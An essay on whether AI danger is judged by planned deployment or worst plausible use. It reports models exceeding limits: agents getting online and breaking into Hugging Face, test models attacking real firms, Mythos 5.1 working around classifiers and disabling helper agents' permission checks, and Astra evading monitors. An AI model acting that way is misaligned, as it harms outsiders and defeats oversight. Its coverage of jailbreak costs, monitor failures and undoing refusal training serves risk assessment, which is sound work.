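# Defining AI danger by intended deployment or by worst plausible deployment

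## One model, two verdicts: the question and its background

A catastrophically dangerous AI model is, roughly, one that could cause harm on a very large scale or help somebody else cause it. The usual examples are an engineered pandemic, a cyberattack that takes down a country's infrastructure, and AI systems that people can no longer control. Developers, governments and safety researchers need to know which models belong in this category because the classification affects who may use a model, how heavily its developer has to guard it, and whether anyone should be training the next one. Developers normally put restrictions on a model before letting people use it, and the definition leaves open whether to judge the model by what it would do with those restrictions in place or by what somebody could do with it after removing them. These two approaches can give opposite answers.

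On 9 November 2026, for example, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes as "the same underlying model". Anyone can use Fable because it has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that want Mythos have to apply through one verification programme for security work or another for the life sciences. Both models are the same price. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says the only difference is that Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in cybersecurity and biology.

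Is the model behind Mythos and Fable catastrophically dangerous? Anthropic says on its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, that the model needs safeguards because people could misuse its abilities to mount wide-reaching cyberattacks or build dangerous bioweapons. Classing Mythos as dangerous and Fable as not dangerous is enough for deciding who gets an account, but it doesn't help in applying a rule to the model itself. Such a rule might require developers to keep dangerous models under heavy guard, or to stop training beyond a certain level of danger. Since Mythos and Fable are the same model, somebody has to decide which restrictions, if any, to assume when judging whether the rule applies.

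### What the two products share

A language model's behaviour comes from its *weights*, a very long list of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. The weights are stored as files, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own hardware or train it further to change its behaviour. *Safeguards* are measures that limit the harm from a model in use, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring it, restricting who has access, and isolating it from other systems. Most safeguards are separate from the weights and run on the developer's machines, so a copy of the weights does not include them. Refusal training is an exception because it changes the weights, but someone who has the weights can try to train the refusals out.

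Fable and Mythos differ mostly in the safeguards around the model. When Anthropic launched the first pair in June 2026, it explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that separate AI systems, called classifiers, detect requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier fires, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. No classifier fired in more than 95% of sessions, and in those sessions Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5.

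In the remaining sessions the two products can differ greatly. The clearest figures are for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026 with identical weights. Mythos 5.1 was the strongest cyber model Anthropic had released. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document for that release, reports that testers gave Mythos 5.1 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, and had it write attacks on them with the safeguards off. In 222 of 410 runs it executed arbitrary code, the most an attacker can hope for from such a flaw. Anthropic reported no scores for Fable 5.1. Its classifiers fired consistently on the cyber tests and Opus 4.8 took over, so Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gives an attacker no more help than Opus 4.8 already gave. That holds for the tests Anthropic ran, but perhaps not for every security task, since Fable 5.1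 lets any user hunt for vulnerabilities in source code.

The two verdicts are consistent as long as ability is kept separate from risk. An ability is something a model can do when someone tries hard enough to get it out. Risk is how likely harm is and how bad it would be, which also depends on who has the model, what they want and what stands in their way. Anthropic makes this distinction for biology. As a precaution, without being certain, it treats Mythos 5.1 as able to give significant help to someone with an undergraduate science degree who wants to make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon. It still judges the risk of catastrophe from such weapons to be low, though "still not negligible", because of its protections, which include the classifiers, controls on who may be exempted from them, a bounty programme, and security against theft of the weights.

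Classifiers reduce the risk from people who use the model through Anthropic's service, while security against theft is meant to prevent anyone from using it in any other way. If that security fails, even good classifiers do little to stop the thief from misusing the model. The verdict of low risk therefore depends on a forecast that the model won't be stolen, as well as on a measurement of how well the classifiers work.

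Mythos is also restricted, since Anthropic vets its users and relaxes only some of the safeguards for them. For some weapons tests on the 5.1 model, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" snapshot, an earlier version from the training process without the usual safeguards, because refusals would have lowered the scores. Someone who stole the weights would aim for something similar. Fable and Mythos are both planned deployments, with Mythos the less restricted of the two, and Anthropic does not sell access to the configuration that worries people most.

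### Two tests and three routes

The two ways of judging a model need names:

> *The planned-deployment test*: judge a model by the harm one should expect under the restrictions its developer intends to keep in place.

> *The worst-use test*: judge a model by the greatest harm a plausible actor could cause with it once the restrictions are gone.

The word "plausible" limits the worst case to deployments that could realistically happen. This includes use by a foreign intelligence service with a large budget, but not by a lone teenager with a thousand data centres.

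The verdict on Mythos-class models has already changed once, and whether the change made sense depends on which of the two tests is applied. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the first of these models, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. Axios, in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), pointed out that the company had regarded no existing safeguards as sufficient for such a model, then released a public version less than three months later. The models had not become less capable, and Anthropic told its partners to expect Mythos 5 to be comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. The safeguards had improved, and there was some evidence of this. Over 1,000 hours of attempts in a bug bounty turned up no universal jailbreak, meaning a general-purpose way past the filters, although the UK's AI Security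 Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test.

Two people can agree on every measurement of a model and still disagree about whether better safeguards should change their minds about how dangerous it is. Safeguards are a good reason to do so under the planned-deployment test, but not under the worst-use test, which considers a copy of the model running without them.

A model can end up running without safeguards through three *exposure routes*. Somebody can steal the weights, or an insider can leak them. A developer can publish the weights for anyone to download, which is called open release. Or a rival can build a model with equivalent abilities, which is called replication. In that case the dangerous model is a different one, and nothing has to leave the original developer. A rival can also take a shortcut called *distillation*, which means training its own model on the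 stronger model's outputs. Anthropic built one of Fable 5's classifiers to catch distillation, reasoning that it could spread near-frontier abilities in models that somebody then releases without appropriate safeguards.

### Harm by people and harm by the model

So far the examples have been about *misuse*, where a person wants to do harm and the model helps. The other worry is *misalignment*, where the model causes harm of its own accord by acting on aims that its developers and users did not intend. The two call for different safeguards. A filter that catches questions about viruses does not change the model's aims, though it may hinder a misaligned model that tries to hack something. Anthropic made the same assumption in June. It found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5 would be similar, since the two are the same underlying model.

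Both tests apply to misalignment as well as misuse, and they can give different verdicts there too. In the September document, Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1, on rare occasions, working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. Very rarely, the model also launched helper agents with their permission checks disabled. Together, these cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs monitored. The model seems to have been trying to finish the user's task, and Anthropic found no evidence that it was pursuing an independent goal. The company rated the overall risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, up from "very low", because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less confident. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with the same rating for the 5.2 model.

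That is a verdict on the planned deployment, and it rests partly on the fact that somebody was watching. To apply the worst-use test, we have to imagine the same tendencies in a copy that nobody watches, with an internet connection and perhaps some money, after an owner in a hurry has trained away whatever made it cautious. The owner only has to be careless for this to happen, so the worst use for misalignment purposes may be one where the user means no harm. This is one reason to keep misalignment and misuse separate.

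### The window for alignment research

The choice between the tests bears on some AI companies' current plan to have AI do much of the work of making AI safe. *Alignment research* is, broadly, research on getting AI systems to behave as people intend. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a series of essays on the plan in 2025, uses the term for both shaping an AI's motives and setting local limits on what it can do, such as oversight and monitoring. He excludes efforts to make the wider world more robust, such as better cybersecurity for everyone. AIs already do some alignment research, such as labeling neurons inside other models and reading other models' written reasoning for signs of cheating.

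In a companion essay, Carlsmith argues that we need a great deal more of this because of speed. AI labour may greatly accelerate the work of making AI more capable. If safety work has to wait for human researchers, who are slow and scarce, it will fall behind unless somebody holds capabilities back, and Carlsmith doubts that anybody will manage that for long. He therefore wants AIs that can safely do alignment research at or above the level of the best human experts. He is most hopeful about empirical work, where an experiment can show whether an idea is good. Conceptual work is harder to hand over, since often the only way to check it is for people to think about it, and people disagree.

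An AI that is this good at research may be good at other things too, which is why timing matters. Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot", a zone of AI development in which two conditions hold:

1. Frontier AIs are capable enough to improve safety radically, if people succeed in drawing those capabilities out. ("Safety" here covers technical progress, the evaluation of risk, and the capacity to restrain AI development.)
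2. These AIs are not able to disempower humanity, "given our countermeasures".

Countermeasures are efforts to restrict the AIs' options. In a note, Carlsmith states the second condition more exactly: the AIs have no option for disempowering humanity that would succeed with non-trivial probability. This condition concerns only what the AIs could do, so an AI that wants to take over still satisfies it as long as every attempt would fail.

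From here on, *the window* means the period in which AI is capable enough to help greatly with alignment research but not yet catastrophically dangerous. This is close to Carlsmith's idea of a sweet spot, but he has in mind AIs that take power from humanity, whereas catastrophic danger here also includes what people might do with AI. He is unsure whether there will be a sweet spot, or whether it would last long enough to be useful.

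The second condition favours the planned-deployment test. Suppose a laboratory has an AI that could take over if left unsupervised with an internet connection. The laboratory keeps it isolated, and another system reads everything it writes, so it has no option to take over. Both conditions hold, and the laboratory can use the AI for alignment work. Now suppose somebody copies the weights and runs them in a warehouse with no isolation or monitor. The copy has the option to take over, even though its weights are the same.

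"Our" could be read more broadly to include the whole world's countermeasures. On that reading, a copy in the warehouse ends the sweet spot for everyone, which seems right. But the condition still depends on the restrictions that actually hold, so the AI counts as safe to use until the theft happens, even if the theft is easy and likely. Someone who favours the worst-use test would object to this. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay similarly complained that different actors have different danger lines and that humanity's survival depends on all of them. Carlsmith replied that an earlier essay had acknowledged the importance of multiple actors, and that he had chosen the simpler picture knowing what it left out.

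Carlsmith adds that people can enlarge the sweet spot by improving their countermeasures. On the worst-use test, this is true only of countermeasures that hinder every copy, wherever it runs, such as more secure software across the world or faster vaccine production. A better monitor inside the laboratory is worth having, but it does nothing about the copy in the warehouse.

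## Judging a model by its planned deployment

The planned-deployment test requires estimating how much harm would get past a particular set of restrictions. AI companies already do something like this. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a two-stage process. A developer first checks whether a model has abilities that could enable severe harm. If it does, the second stage is the planned-deployment test, in which the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the *residual risk* (the risk that remains with the safeguards in place) is acceptable for the deployment it plans.

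### From a list of users to a residual risk

The assessor begins by asking who will use the model, which tools it will have and what it may do without asking permission. An *agent*, a model that carries out tasks on its own by running code or using websites, can do more damage than a chatbot that only answers questions. An agent with read-only access to a database might leak the records but can't delete them.

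The next step is to list the safeguards and consider how well each one works in the planned deployment. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, for instance, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that a user may be able to supply it in a prompt. Someone who can train the model further may need only a few dozen harmful examples to undo its refusal training, though most chatbot customers don't have that access. Access controls, such as identity checks, reduce the number of people who can try to get around the other safeguards.

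OpenAI had to make such a judgement in September 2026 about GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the level of cyber ability it classifies as Critical. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI still released it broadly, after training it to resist jailbreaks and to be more cautious with users flagged as high-risk. It monitored for misaligned behaviour whenever outside users ran the model with tools. Internally, it isolated the model more strictly, encrypted saved copies, and required the model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it.

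The assessor then has to estimate how often the safeguards fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people make 10,000 serious attempts a year to get help with a weapon from a public chatbot. One filter reads the requests and another reads the answers, and each misses 5% of the attempts. If the filters fail independently, so that an attempt which beats one has no better chance than any other of beating the second, the chance that both miss is

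0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

or 0.25%, and 25 attempts get through in a year. Now suppose that the same attempts fool both filters. The second filter catches nothing that the first one missed, so 5% get through, which is 500 attempts. Anyone who tested the filters separately would have found a 5% miss rate for each in both cases.

What the assessor needs to know is how often the second filter fails on attempts that have already beaten the first:

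P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

The last term is 5% in the independent case and 100% in the other. At 50%, 250 attempts would get through. Attackers tend to raise the term because they look for disguises that work against the whole system, and a disguise that gets past one filter may well get past another that reads the same text.

Safeguards can also fail together when nobody is attacking them. Anthropic found an example when it tried new monitors on the record of a cybersecurity test that had gone wrong. The model in the test, Claude Mythos 5, had attacked real systems while repeatedly writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. One monitor accepted this claim and raised no alarm, so the model's caution and the monitor meant to back it up failed for the same reason. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers testing safeguards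 both individually and in combination.

Finally, the assessor has to estimate how many successful attempts would lead to harm. Most people who get a dangerous answer will still fail to cause harm, because they lack the skill or the materials, or lose their nerve. If one in 1,000 successful attempts led to a catastrophe, the residual risk would be one catastrophe every 40 years if the filters fail independently and one every two years if they fail together. A developer might accept the first figure but not the second, so the verdict could depend entirely on the correlation between the filters, which is hard to measure.

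Even this calculation overstates how well the safeguards work if attackers are persistent. Someone who keeps trying new approaches, each with a 0.25% chance of success, has a 50% chance of getting through within about 280 tries. If each approach has a 5% chance, it takes about 14. A developer can close accounts that keep trying, but attackers can open new ones, and a method that works once may work again on other requests.

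Developers are far from having real numbers for every step of this arithmetic. They would like to write safety cases, as other safety-critical industries do. These are structured arguments from evidence that a system's risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls them a goal, and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because AI models show new complexity at each level of ability.

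### The case for counting safeguards

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) makes the best-known argument for judging AI in context. It argues that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a question about AI safety by looking at a model alone. In phishing, for example, a criminal sends an email to trick somebody into opening a harmful link. The email may say only that a project has an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click. Only the page behind the link is malicious, and the model that writes the email has no access to that page. Its developer could therefore make it refuse to write phishing emails only by making it refuse to write any emails at all.

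Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about biological weapons. Information on making pathogens was already on the internet, and a terrorist's main difficulties were getting materials, growing cultures without killing them or getting infected, and spreading the pathogen. A model might help with some of this, but most of the terrorist's questions would be about ordinary biology. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is a waste of time to ask whether someone can misuse a model, because the answer is always yes. They would rather ask about *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible.

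This is a good argument for looking at context, but it supports the planned-deployment test less than it might seem to. The defences that Narayanan and Kapoor favour mostly work outside the developer's service. An email scanner protects people from phishing whether the email came from a well-guarded chatbot, a stolen copy of a model or a person. A developer's filter has much the same problem as the model, because it also receives a harmless-looking request for an email. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that a developer running its own service can look back over hundreds of requests from one account and spot a pattern, which is easier than judging each request as it arrives. The developer loses this advantage when somebody else runs the model.

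Some of the argument is also dated. The phishing example works because the model does one innocent-looking part of the job and the criminal does the rest. An agent that carries out a whole attack does the incriminating parts too, so a monitor has more to notice. Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated this, and wanted testers to give early warning if AI became able to automate a complex attack from start to finish. They also limited their claim mainly to misuse and thought it applied less strongly to accidents. Cullen O'Keefe, replying in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, still thought they had gone too far. O'Keefe argued that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it or the place where people use it, and that deciding which takes judgement.

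A simpler argument for the test is that it gives developers a reason to build safeguards. Good safeguards cost money and annoy customers. If a regulator or the public judged models by their abilities alone, a developer that spent a year building filters would get the same verdict as one that had built none, and a developer that cared mainly about the verdict would not build them.

Safeguards make a large enough difference to be worth rewarding. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues, who work with the research organisation FAR.AI, compared how hard it was to get dangerous help from the leading models of four companies (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They tried 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 that an expert had put together, with harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives and cyberattacks. They called a jailbreak universal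 if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in any one of these areas.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

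The $14,000 figure in FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is a statistical lower bound on the cost of jailbreaking the model, because nobody succeeded. It is more than 200 times the cost for Grok. The costs assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

Timm and colleagues credit the stronger results to more than a year of work on layered defences, and say the other developers could prevent these failures with methods that are already public. Anthropic's and OpenAI's previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had also held up. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 improved on Grok 4.3 only in biology, where the expert-guided search found no universal jailbreaks, compared with ten in the older model.

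A model that scores zero may still be vulnerable to jailbreaks. If none of 1,000 random jailbreaks works, then by the usual rule of thumb up to about 0.3% of all such jailbreaks might still work. FAR.AI's toolkit can assemble more than 100 million of them, so as many as 300,000 untried jailbreaks could work. The automated graders also missed about 24% of the successes that people identified in a sample. And the comparison left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which cost more but can be especially effective against the most robust models. It is good news that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are expensive to break with common attacks, but the comparison doesn't measure how often their safeguards would fail against a patient expert.

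FAR.AI warns that terrorists could shop around for a model that will help them, so an attacker who fails with Fable may try another. This hardly affects the verdict on Fable's own deployment. But the risk to the world depends more on the weakest safeguards around any model that is capable enough, so we can infer little about it from a low residual risk for each of the two best-guarded models.

### When the plan and the deployment come apart

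This assumes that the developer will follow its plan and that the restrictions will work roughly as described. In 2026, several models under test reached real computer systems they were not supposed to access.

The largest case involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces most of the trouble to one research model, which the company never intended to release. Agents running on it were supposed to have no internet access, but they got online, found ways to communicate with each other, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems.

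The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, while looking for answers to the test. Many of the test's problems may have been impossible. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised.

One OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this was. They closed some gaps and the tests resumed. By the time a security alert led OpenAI to investigate on 19 July, the agents had been inside Hugging Face's systems for about a week. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. That is reassuring about the products, but these agents were running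 without those guardrails.

The planned-deployment test could have given a badly wrong result here. If "deployment" means release to customers, this model had no planned deployment. It would have passed more easily than any chatbot on the market because, under that definition, it had no users to misuse it and therefore no risk to estimate.

Anthropic's four incidents were smaller. Its September 2026 assessment describes security exercises, all built by the same outside partner, in which Claude models had to break into a fictional target. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave it to them. The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, as is normal in such tests. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one. Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and used what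 it got from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into other people's accounts, then stopped when it identified them as real. Anthropic hasn't yet examined the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6, in the same depth.

Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three incidents that Anthropic studied closely. Anthropic also believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. Both points describe a deployment that didn't take place, even if they are true. Anthropic also took until August to find the Opus 4.6 incident, which happened in January. A first search through some 141,000 transcripts had missed it.

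A plan can still look sound after a misconfiguration, but a model can also behave unexpectedly when its permissions are as planned. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a separate case in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, without cyber safeguards, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

These were all tests, which often require weaker safeguards. But developers also use new models for their own work, sometimes before anyone outside has access. OpenAI paused internal use of one new model after incidents in which it got around restrictions. In one, it evaded a security scanner through a series of steps that could each look acceptable alone. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treated research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with separate safeguards.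 An assessor needs to apply the test to each stage, because a low figure for external deployment doesn't establish a low figure for the other two.

The figures can also go out of date when the model changes and the safeguards do not. Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's alignment tests, but OpenAI found that it was also better at controlling its written reasoning, which the monitors rely on. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. At least under those conditions, a miss rate measured on GPT-5.6 Sol would have been too low for Astra.

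Insiders are a further difficulty, because the plan counts them as authorised users. In the earlier example with 10,000 attempts a year and independent filters, 25 attempts by outsiders get through. If 500 employees can use a version without filters and one of them tries to misuse it each year, that adds only one successful attempt to the 25. But if the developer improves its filters until only one outside attempt gets through each year, the employee accounts for half of the successful attempts, and perhaps more than half of the danger, since employees know the model well and can give it more computing power. Logging what staff do and requiring a second person's approval would help, though less against senior executives, who might be able to switch off the logging.

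Executives can also change the plan for legitimate reasons, as Anthropic did when it put a Mythos-class model on public sale behind new safeguards. Safeguards can weaken too. OpenAI says that monitoring Astra's outside use takes significant computing power, and a company that is short of computing power or losing customers to a rival might monitor less. The model would be the same, but an assessment based on full monitoring would no longer apply.

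### Judging the deployment that actually happens

A defender of the test can accept all these cases and argue that they show only that people misapplied it. The assessor should judge the actual deployment, including everywhere the developer runs the model, with the safeguards actually in use there. On this version of the test, OpenAI's research model was dangerous, because it ran as a large group of agents with reduced safeguards and an isolation system that failed to contain them. The assessor should also count insiders as users, and reassess the model if the company changes its safeguards or its customers.

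This is a good reply, and OpenAI has moved in this direction. It paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. In its guidelines on safety cases, it also says that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). This requirement would apply long before a model has customers.

People deciding whether to run a model don't yet know what its actual deployment will be. OpenAI didn't learn what its agents were doing until after the break-in, and Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its incidents. The most an assessor can do beforehand is estimate how likely the plan is to fail and include that probability in the assessment. If there is a 2% chance each year that a test environment has an open internet connection, the assessor should count 2% of the harm the model would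 do with one. The 2026 incidents give some reason to use higher probabilities than developers would have used before, though it isn't clear from them how much higher.

Judging a model by its planned deployment also leaves out events outside the developer's control, such as what a thief does with stolen weights. An assessor could account for theft in the same way as a faulty test environment, by multiplying its probability by the harm that would follow. But that harm would come from a model without safeguards, so estimating it would require much of the worst-use test. A rival's equivalent model is even harder to include because it is not a deployment of the original model, however soon it follows.

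Judging a model by its planned deployment is also circular if the verdict is meant to determine how carefully the developer must guard the model. Suppose a law requires strong safeguards only for dangerous models, and a developer's safeguards are strong enough to keep the expected harm low. The model then counts as not dangerous, so the law no longer requires those safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's two-stage process avoids this because the developer first assesses what the model can do and only afterwards considers the effect of its safeguards.

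## Judging a model by its worst plausible use

The worst-use test also begins with what a model can do, but it never adds the developer's safeguards back in. The assessor removes them, draws out as much ability as possible, decides who might have a copy, and estimates how much harm those people could cause. The test assumes that a copy has gotten out and treats the likelihood of that as a separate question.

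### From the released model to an estimate of harm

The assessor can ignore the developer's filters and monitors, which don't come with a copy of the weights, but has to undo the refusal training or some of the scores will be too low. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's staff tested gpt-oss, a model whose weights the company published in August 2025. The version meant for release scored zero on a set of long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, because it refused to answer. After the researchers trained the refusals away and trained the model further in biology, it beat their rough estimate of expert performance, which was 20%.

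*Elicitation* means drawing out the most a model can do. An assessor can train the model further, give it tools, word the task better, or let it work for longer. Working time makes a large difference. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the length of the longest cybersecurity tasks that a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long they would take a skilled human. For the best models, the estimate was roughly 2 hours when each attempt could use 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and 14 hours when it could use 50 million. AISI therefore treats ability as a curve that rises with computing power, and a single score as one point on it.

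Extra tokens raise scores a lot in some subjects and hardly at all in others. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave models far more tokens than testers usually allow. Scores rose by about 12 percentage points on both expert-level mathematics and a broad exam of expert knowledge, but by only 0.3 on medical conversations. On a set of 71 hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so even those scores were lower than the models could have reached with more.

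Some of the abilities an attacker gets from further training may be new to the model. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) uses "elicitation" only for making a model more reliable at things it could already do, and "creation" for extending what it can reach. The worst-use test has to count both, provided the attacker has the resources for them, because the harm to victims is the same either way. The limit is an attacker who could build the whole model from scratch, since that attacker doesn't need this one.

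Estimating harm takes more than an ability score. AISI's simulated networks have no defenders watching them, and a model's answers to questions about growing a virus don't show whether someone using it could grow one. Uplift trials get a little closer by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a trial from March 2026 in which novices with several leading models did biosecurity knowledge tasks about four times as accurately as novices with only an internet search. This is good evidence that models help novices with the knowledge, but it doesn't show how they would do in a laboratory. The assessor still has to guess how many people would try, how many would fail for other reasons, and how much harm the rest would do, and these guesses are no more reliable than the ones in a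 planned-deployment assessment.

### What "plausible" has to settle

If there is no limit on who holds the model, the test can't show whether the danger comes from the model or from the person who holds it. Zhang proposes that developers describe the attacker before testing, using six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the relevant field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

Few developers are that specific. Zhang reviewed twelve companies' safety policies and found one fairly full description of an attacker, in a 2024 policy from the AI company Magic. That attacker is a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Other companies refer to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining the terms, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker. Vague descriptions make the tests hard to design. For example, Zhang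 asks whether a model should get five tries at each problem or a hundred, and the answer depends on how much time and money the attacker has.

In one of AISI's tests, the verdict on a model depends on how many tokens a plausible attacker can use. The test, called The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network. The attacker has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. No model AISI tested could finish with fewer than 30 million tokens. Suppose an assessor calls a model dangerous if it can finish this attack alone. If a plausible attacker can use 10 million tokens per attempt, none of the tested models is dangerous. If the limit is 100 million, at least one is, because Claude Mythos Preview has completed the attack.

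Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens adds little to the cost of a run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. At the Opus price, the two limits are less than $80 apart. Mythos Preview may cost more, but even at ten times the price the gap would be under $800. No attacker serious about breaking into a company would stop at 10 million tokens to save that much, so the lower limit would reflect the tester's budget rather than the attacker's.

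The list of plausible holders should also include people who mean no harm. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) points out that further training can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data is harmless. A business that adapts a model for its customers could therefore accidentally release a version with weaker refusals.

Zhang's attributes describe what an attacker has, but not how likely it is that such an attacker exists and wants to use the model. For that, the test needs a minimum probability, which we can call *p*, and a period, such as five years. The worst plausible harm is then the largest *H* for which

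P(somebody causes harm of at least *H* in the period, given that unrestricted copies are out) ≥ *p*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of somebody using the model to kill at least 100 people is 20%, the probability of killing at least 10,000 is 2%, and the probability of killing at least a million is 0.2%. If the assessor considers only these levels and counts a harm as plausible when its probability is at least 1%, the worst plausible harm is 10,000 deaths. Lowering that minimum to 0.1% makes it a million. A government that worries about rare disasters would choose a low minimum, and a purely technical argument can't show that this choice is wrong.

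Because this definition says "somebody", an assessor has to estimate the chance that at least one group causes a catastrophe. If 1,000 groups each have a 1 in 10,000 chance and act independently, the combined chance is almost 10%, yet an assessor who considers them one at a time can dismiss each as implausible. Which groups count depends on how the model was obtained. After a theft by an intelligence service, there may be a single, very capable holder, whereas after an open release the assessor has to consider everybody.

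### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues made many of these choices explicitly in their study of gpt-oss. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the means to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars. This attacker could train gpt-oss much further but could not have built an equally capable model. The researchers then took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's own training methods. They trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another in cybersecurity, practising on 264 hacking challenges.

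They wanted to know whether either version would reach the level OpenAI calls High. In biology, this means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. They compared both versions with several open models and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High.

In biology, the altered gpt-oss did one point better than o3 on one of the four internal tests and worse on the other three. On four further tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and roughly 3 to 5 points better than the open model DeepSeek R1 with a browser. The cybersecurity training made little difference, and o3 stayed ahead. In simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it had hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either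 field, and the company released it.

Wallace and colleagues also considered an attacker who keeps trying, and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking challenge to solve 75% of them. They thought a well-funded attacker might make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, where nobody is watching, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system. So even with a fixed budget, what counts as plausible depends on the kind of attack.

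The study's main strength is that its simulated attacker was more capable than most real ones would be. Few criminals have OpenAI's training methods, so a failure to reach High is more informative than it would be from an ordinary testing team. Even so, the researchers list several reasons they may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. Their training sets were small, their tools were basic, and they did not try retraining the model on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. They also left the rival open models unaltered, which understates what an attacker could do with those. This matters more for the claim that gpt-oss added little to the existing danger than for the claim that it was below High.

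METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over what it published. METR made 17 recommendations and OpenAI adopted nine. Of the six that METR considered most urgent, OpenAI carried out five and partly addressed the sixth, which was to set clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had fixed internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders can therefore check that gpt-oss was mostly weaker than o3, but not whether o3 itself was safely below the High threshold. METR noted that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology evaluations. The judgement that o3 was below High therefore depended heavily on the fourth, which tested whether it could find errors in laboratory protocols.

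The description of the attacker also has a gap, which METR mentions in a footnote. A biology start-up with no bad intentions might retrain gpt-oss heavily for its own work, spend far more than a criminal could, and publish the result. A criminal could then download the improved model for free, so an attacker's budget does not limit how much training the model has had. OpenAI treated this case as out of scope.

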